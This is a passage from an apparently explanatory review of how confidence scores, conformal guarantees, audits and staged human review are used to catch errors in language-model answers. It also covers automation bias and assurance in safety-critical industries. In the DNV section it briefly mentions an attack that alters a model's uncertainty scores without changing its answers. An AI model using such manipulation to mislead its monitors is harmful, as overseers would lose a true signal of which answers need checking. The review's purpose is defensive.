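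Chen, Chen and colleagues (March 2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, measured how much useful content remains after filtering. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model source texts to answer from.) They tested biographies, competition mathematics and questions from search engines, and always supplied a suitable source text, so bad searches could not explain the results. At strict targets, every scoring method discarded many true claims and left many answers empty. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim and the share that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. Filtering can only lower the second share, because it never adds missing information.

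Using a larger language model to score the claims did not reliably help. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as the language models. By the paper's estimates, the small model needs about 30 times less computation for the same amount of text than gpt-oss-20b, which needs the least of the language models compared.

### When the examples no longer match

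Chen and colleagues also tested labelled examples from a different model, filtering Qwen3-4B's answers with a cut-off based on 50 examples written by GPT-4. The share of fully factual answers fell below the target, especially at strict targets and most of all in mathematics. The method did much better with 50 examples from Qwen3-4B's own answers. Differences in labelling may explain some of the gap, since people had labelled the GPT-4 examples while the researchers generally used GPT-5-nano. With only 50 examples, chance alone can also move the result by about 4 percentage points at a 90% target. A few scoring methods stayed above the target with the GPT-4 examples, but they deleted many more true claims and did not work consistently with other models.

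In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully factual answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. The researchers then added false claims to the labelled examples too. When 25% of the claims in new answers were false replacements, adding 25% to the examples brought the share back to the target, but adding 10% was not enough. The resulting stricter cut-off left many more answers empty, and a developer would rarely know the right percentage in advance.

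A change in subject matter can also break the guarantee. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on one of 17 MMLU subjects and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. Each of the 16 open models fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

Their repair gives more weight to labelled examples that look like the new questions. A program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell the old subject from the new one. An example gets a high weight wᵢ if the classifier finds it hard to distinguish from the new questions or mistakes it for one. The threshold is then the smallest q that satisfies

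Σ wᵢ (over examples with a score of q or less) ≥ (1 − α) · (Σ wᵢ + λ)

where λ is the largest weight. If the subjects don't differ, all the weights are 1. With 99 examples and a 10% target, the right-hand side is then 90 and the rule gives the 90th smallest score again.

The weighting raised the median result for every model and helped most where the standard method had fallen furthest short, but it made the sets somewhat larger. It needs a batch of questions from the new subject, though not their answers. Its guarantee is weaker than the original by an amount that depends on how differently the model performs on the two subjects. Nobody can measure that amount without labelled answers from the new subject.

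This repair would not help if the questions stayed the same but the model's probabilities changed. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied this case by varying two settings that operators often change after testing a model: the numerical precision of its calculations, which is lowered to save memory, and the temperature applied to its token probabilities. They tested 12 combinations, from three precisions and four temperatures, on eight small models and four benchmarks.

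Changing the temperature can change which answers pass a fixed threshold. With two options, for example, halving the temperature squares the odds between them, so a right answer with a probability of 10% falls to about 1%. A threshold that keeps options with at least 5% would then drop the right answer, which it kept before the change.

The next table gives averages over the eight models at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 90%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and CommonsenseQA questions have five.

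| Settings used to choose the threshold | MMLU-Pro: sets with the right answer | MMLU-Pro: options kept | CommonsenseQA: sets with the right answer | CommonsenseQA: options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90% | 7.1 | 91% | 2.0 |
| A different combination, average | 64% | 4.0 | 83% | 1.4 |
| A different combination, worst | 51% | 2.6 | 79% | 1.2 |
| Examples from all 12 pooled | 69% | 4.4 | 82% | 1.3 |
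| Largest of the 12 thresholds | 92% | 7.5 | 91% | 2.1 |
| Largest among the plausible combinations | 97% | 8.6 | 97% | 3.2 |

The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks, and a mismatch sometimes made the sets larger than necessary instead of too small. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple ordering of the settings that would let an operator predict the result.

Their last three rows show possible repairs for operators who don't know which settings will be in use. Pooling failed here because it works only on average over the same mix of settings, and the system always ran with one combination. Taking the largest threshold protects every combination that the operator has tested. It enlarged the sets only slightly here, probably because the settings in use already needed one of the highest thresholds, and it would enlarge them more with other settings. The last method infers from the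 model's probabilities which combinations are plausible and takes the largest threshold among them. Its sets are the largest because it has to allow for mistakes in that inference.

An operator who knows the settings can avoid these problems by choosing the threshold again after each change. Even then, the guarantee may not be very useful. On MMLU-Pro, these models met the 90% target only by keeping about seven of up to ten answer options.

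### What a plain audit can establish

A developer can also estimate how often accepted answers are wrong by checking a random sample of them. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. So if a reviewer checks such a sample and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. The bound would be about 1.6% with one error and about 2.6% with three.

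The audit measures the error rate among the answers that users receive, a rate that conformal prediction doesn't control. It works with any way of accepting answers, including a proof checker, a panel of judges or a confidence threshold. However, developers can't use it to choose the threshold. A developer who tries 20 thresholds, audits each with a fresh sample and keeps one that passes loses the 95% guarantee. If the error rate were 1% at every threshold, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 samples contained no errors. The usual solution is to choose the threshold on one set of answers and audit it on another.

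Like the conformal guarantee, the bound applies to the average error rate across all answers. If only 10 of the 300 answers concern medicine, finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for medical answers. Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only four in five, finding no errors in the 300 answers gives a bound of about 1.25%.

The bound also holds only while the model, its settings, the questions and the acceptance rule stay the same. Suppose a system releases answers with at least 90% confidence, and an operator halves the temperature. If there are only two possible answers, one that had 80% confidence now has 94%. The system therefore releases answers it used to withhold, which the old audit did not cover. Regularly sampling answers from live use can catch such changes, but answers from before and after a change need to be counted separately.

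## Using confidence to decide what gets checked

A confidence threshold determines which answers a system releases and which it holds back, but the held-back answers still have to be dealt with. Many researchers now use confidence scores to decide which answers get a resource-intensive check. This works if the scores rank answers well enough for the checks to find more errors than they would on randomly chosen answers, even if the scores can't establish that an answer is right.

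### The sequence of checks

A staged system starts with a score that takes very little compute, such as the probability the model gave its answer, its stated confidence, or a second model's disagreement. The system releases answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a stronger verifier, which may be a larger model, a test suite or a search for sources. Answers that the stronger verifier rejects or can't settle go to a person. The operator records the person's decisions and uses them to adjust the threshold.

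The weak point of a confidence threshold is that it releases confident errors before they reach the stronger verifier. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that one failed requirement is enough to reject an answer, while accepting it takes evidence on every requirement. Checks that take little compute are therefore better suited to rejecting answers than to accepting them, but a confidence threshold uses such a check to accept.

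*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this can work for judging which of two responses is better. The first judge, JEV, is a commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability for each possible verdict. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6 Astra cost about $12. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence met a threshold fixed in advance, and sent the other 31% of the 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

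Savings were smaller on harder tasks. On two new sets of pairs, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. JEV's confidence also detected its errors less well when the wrong response had the more elaborate style, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the styles matched.

Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples from the intended task. An operator who picked the threshold that looked best on about 100 examples had about a 45% chance of losing more than two points of accuracy. Li and colleagues cut that chance to about 5% by choosing the threshold using the lower end of a confidence interval for accuracy.

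### What a limited number of reviews can achieve

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 200. They correct 90% of the errors they see and don't change correct answers. The number of errors left depends on which 200 answers they check.

| Answers checked | Errors seen | Errors corrected | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 20 | 18 | 8.2% |
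| The 200 least confident, if they contain 60 errors | 60 | 54 | 4.6% |
| The 150 least confident, if they contain 50 errors, and 50 of the rest at random | 53 | 48 | 5.2% |
| 200 chosen by a perfect ranking | 100 | 90 | 1.0% |

Checking the 200 least confident answers cuts the error rate by more than half but leaves 40 errors among the other 800. Nobody checks those 800 answers, so the reviewers' records would be the same whether the unchecked answers contained 4 errors or 400. Reviewers could tell from their records that the threshold is too high, because many answers in their queue would be right, but they could not tell that it is too low.

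The operator therefore has to use some checks on a random sample of the confident answers, as in the third row. In this example, doing so raises the final error rate by 0.6 percentage points. A sample of 50 would contain about three errors, which is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 17%. After ten similar batches, the operator would have 500 sampled answers, enough to narrow the range to roughly 4% to 8% if the system had not changed.

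On real tasks, reviewers using confidence scores may find fewer errors than the 60% assumed here. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. Qwen3-8B got about 30% of them wrong. Reviewers who checked a fifth of its answers would find 20% of the errors if they chose at random, 37% if they started with the lowest P(True) scores, and 45% if they ranked the answers with a linear probe on the model's activations. Even with a perfect ranking, they would find only about two thirds, because there were more errors than reviews.

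The same review budget caught a much smaller share of the errors that the model repeated in eight further attempts. P(True), alone or combined with token probabilities, found 7 to 25% of these errors across the three models, while random review would have found 20%. The 7% result was for P(True) on Llama-3.1-8B, where using the score was worse than random review. Probes found 26 to 40%, but the AUROC of a probe trained on one set of financial questions fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on another.

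A strict accuracy target can also require reviewers to check most of the answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a financial tool that releases confident answers, sends uncertain ones to a junior analyst and sends the least confident to a senior one. Of the 571 answers the tool marked as reliable, 27 (4.7%) were wrong. In the study's routing tests, reaching 95% accuracy required reviewing 78 or 79% of the answers.

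### One threshold or several

A single threshold assumes that a given score means the same thing in every kind of case. In June, Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, where "heteroskedastic" means that the signal is more reliable for some cases than for others. The tested system computes an uncertainty score from token probabilities, divides it by the expected cost of a check, and checks the outputs with the highest ratios. One version applies a single threshold to all outputs. Another sorts them into four groups by expected cost and gives each group its own threshold, so that it checks about the same share of each.

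The table shows how many of the checked outputs were wrong when the budget was 20% of what checking everything would require. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks whose solutions the system checks by running tests, and MATH is a set of competition problems. The last column shows results for a third version, which chooses between the other two.

| Task and model | Wrong among all outputs | Wrong among checked: one threshold | Wrong among checked: four thresholds | Wrong among checked: chosen after a trial |
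|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 61.0% | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| MBPP, LLaMA3-8B | 64.4% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 80.4% |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 54.5% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 38.4% | 30.8% | 38.5% |
| MATH, LLaMA3-8B | 61.3% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 77.4% |

On the programming tasks, the single threshold did only slightly better than random checking. Qwen3-8B's results show why. In the quarter of programs that took the most resources to check, 71% were wrong, but the uncertainty score barely separated right programs from wrong ones. The single threshold selected 15% of that group for checking and 31% of the group that took the fewest resources, where only 42% were wrong. Separate thresholds selected about 19% of each group.

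On MATH, separate thresholds worsened results, especially for Qwen3-8B. The single threshold already worked well for finding errors, and separate ones spread checks over groups where they found fewer errors. Yang therefore proposes a trial on labelled outputs. The system switches to separate thresholds only if they do at least as well in the trial and the groups differ both in error rate and in how well the score works. This kept most of the gains and avoided the losses, although the trial used half of the data.

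These models are small or old, and the measure counts only the outputs that the system checked, so a system can look good by checking a few easy targets and missing many errors elsewhere. The study still gives an operator a reason to test a score separately on each kind of case before using one threshold for all of them.

### Which errors a check can repair

The answer most likely to be wrong is not always the best one to review. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could fix the error only one time in ten. Another has a 50% chance of being wrong, and a simple lookup would fix the error. Reviewing the first answer fixes 0.09 errors on average, and reviewing the second fixes 0.5.

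Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, put this into a formula for ranking answers:

review value = (risk of error × ease of repair × impact) / cost of review

A test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But about 102 of the errors in the queue ranked by review value could be repaired using the available evidence, compared with about 43 in the queue ranked by risk.

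The second queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In the main example, it included almost every wrong number but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, which are hard to repair. The researchers created the errors themselves and assigned the values for ease and impact, so the test shows what the formula does but not how well people would repair real errors. A reviewer who can't repair an answer can still stop it from reaching a user, but the measure doesn't count this.

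In September 2026, Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, trained a small program, called a router, to predict which check would be worth its cost. For each answer to a FinQA question, the router chooses one of three options. It can release the answer, have the same model look for obvious slips, or have the model solve the problem again without seeing the answer, run the calculation on a calculator and compare the results. To produce training examples, the researchers ran all three options on the 6,251 training questions. The best option for each question is the one with the highest value of

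correct − λ · cost

where "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ sets the price of computation. If the first answer is already right, a check only adds cost. The same is true if the answer is wrong and neither check would repair it, so the formula favours releasing an answer that nothing can fix. A system with human reviewers would need a fourth option that holds such answers back.

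The router uses about 40 features of the question, source text and answer, only three of which come from the model's stated confidence. In tests on 1,147 questions with six models from the GPT-5.4 and Qwen families, routing was generally more accurate than the quick check alone and came close to the full check's accuracy with fewer tokens. For some models it was more accurate than always running the full check, which may change correct answers.

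A decision tree, which learns simple threshold rules, was the weakest of the four kinds of router. Jenq and Shen conclude that the value of a check depends on combinations of features that a few cut-offs can't capture. They did not test a single cut-off on confidence, but it would have had even less information. The comparison with fixed policies somewhat favours routing, because the published curves show only the best of many routers, chosen by their results on the test questions, while each fixed policy had only one result.

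### Learning from the reviewers' decisions

The last step of the sequence uses the reviewers' decisions to correct the scores. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues simulated this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026), using the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Cancer researchers number the successive stages, or "lines", of a patient's treatment, and at each change of drugs they must decide whether a new line begins. GPT-5-mini made these decisions, and the team compared them with those clinicians had made for an earlier study.

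The model's own confidence was of little use for choosing cases, because 96% of its scores were 8 or more out of 10. The researchers' system instead groups similar changes of treatment and estimates how often clinicians overturn the model's decision in each group:

chance of an error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that kind of change. With a π of 0.3 and no reviews, the estimate is 30%. If clinicians then overturn six of ten decisions and π stays the same, the estimate rises to 51%. For each patient, the system multiplies the chances that each decision is right, and it sends the cases with the lowest products to the clinicians. It also gives the model the completed reviews as precedents.

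| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed before at most 5% of patients had an uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By clinicians' earlier decisions | 44.6% |
| By knowing where the errors were | 29.8% |

A real team would have to review more patients than this table suggests, because it couldn't see when the true error rate reached 5%. It would have to rely on the system's estimate, which typically reached 5% after clinicians had reviewed 56% of the patients. The true rate was 2.1% by then, so the estimate was cautious. An estimate based on the model's stated confidence didn't reach 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84%. The simulation treated all the clinicians' decisions as correct.

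### People as checkers

Reviewers may catch far fewer than the 90% of errors assumed in the worked example. When Huang and colleagues tested specialists with hidden claims, the specialists at first judged only 60.8% of the claims correctly. If the reviewers in the example caught 60% of the errors they saw, checking the 200 least confident answers would reduce the error rate to 6.4% instead of 4.6%, and checking 200 random answers would reduce it to only 8.8%. An operator can similarly measure reviewers' catch rate by hiding answers with known errors in the review queue.

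Reviewers may also trust the system too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on this "automation bias" and distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Staged checking makes errors of omission more likely, because reviewers can mistake an unflagged answer for an approved one.

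*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes how researchers measure errors of commission by counting the cases in which a wrong output from the system overrides a person's correct judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants identified something on their own, then saw advice that could contradict them and had the chance to change their answer. They switched to wrong advice 3.9% of the time in one group and 9.0% in the other. The rates may be higher in ordinary review, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first has no judgement of their own to defend.

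According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the system's recommendation reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, and so can check fewer answers in the same time. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Otherwise, they can increase it.

### How readers respond to a displayed score

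Some developers would rather show the confidence score to users and let them decide what to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, October 2026) examines how people respond to such scores. The researchers interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151.

The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so no further check was needed. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

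In the survey, almost 95% said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always. Their most common method was searching online, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice.

In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw no indicator and some saw only sources. The others saw an indicator of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer.

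People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.62 for people who saw low confidence. Even those who saw low confidence considered the answer more accurate than not, on average. Ratings differed by the same small amount between right and wrong answers. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust, although trust had fallen further among people who had seen high confidence.

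Participants judged a single answer to a question they hadn't asked, so people with something at stake may pay more attention to a warning. But the results give little support for displaying a confidence score as the only safety measure. A system that withholds low-confidence answers, or sends them to a reviewer, doesn't depend on users to interpret the score correctly.

### Confidence scores in an assurance argument

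Engineers disagree about how much the approval of an AI system for safety-critical use can rely on confidence scores. DNV, a certification company that works with the shipping and energy industries, takes the more favourable view in *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, which is advice, not a formal standard. The guide describes reliable measurement of uncertainty as becoming a fundamental requirement for safe deployment in such industries. It also calls for certification procedures to test uncertainty methods, tools to monitor them in use, and independent validation. Its reasons for caution include an attack that changes a model's uncertainty scores without changing its answers.

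Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory are more sceptical. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, written for the nuclear industry, they call uncertainty valuable supporting information that cannot by itself determine whether an answer is suitable. Two of their examples show that answers can agree even when they all omit something important. In the first, they asked a model in three different ways for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in reactors, and it answered 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. These answers are right for room temperature, but the true value at 2,000 °F is 125.5, and none of the answers mentioned that stiffness depends on temperature. In the second, three answers agreed that stress slows down control room operators, but none mentioned that some kinds of acute stress speed operators up and cause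 more errors.

Both groups want the scores and differ mainly over whether a good score can count as evidence that an individual answer is correct. The evidence on confident errors favours the sceptics. Scores can still support an assurance argument about the whole procedure if the argument is based on the error rate that remains after checking and the operator sets the acceptable rate in advance.

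An argument for using confidence to decide what gets checked first needs tests on the intended use. The tests should use the same model, settings, kinds of question and reviewers as the finished system. They should measure how many wrong answers get through, with a separate figure for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. A low calibration error on a public benchmark can't replace these tests, and neither can a conformal threshold, because its guarantee holds only on average.

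The operator then has to watch for change. A rise or fall in the share of answers below the threshold is an early warning that takes little effort to track, but confident errors can become more common without changing that share. Detecting such an increase requires continued checks on a random sample of released answers, which also supply the data for the audit bound.

Anyone making this argument also has to specify what happens to low-confidence answers, including when reviewers cannot check them all. If the threshold in the worked example flagged 350 answers one day, the reviewers could still check only 200. Releasing the other 150 would give users the least trusted answers unchecked, so the procedure would have to hold them until someone could check them, or return no answer.
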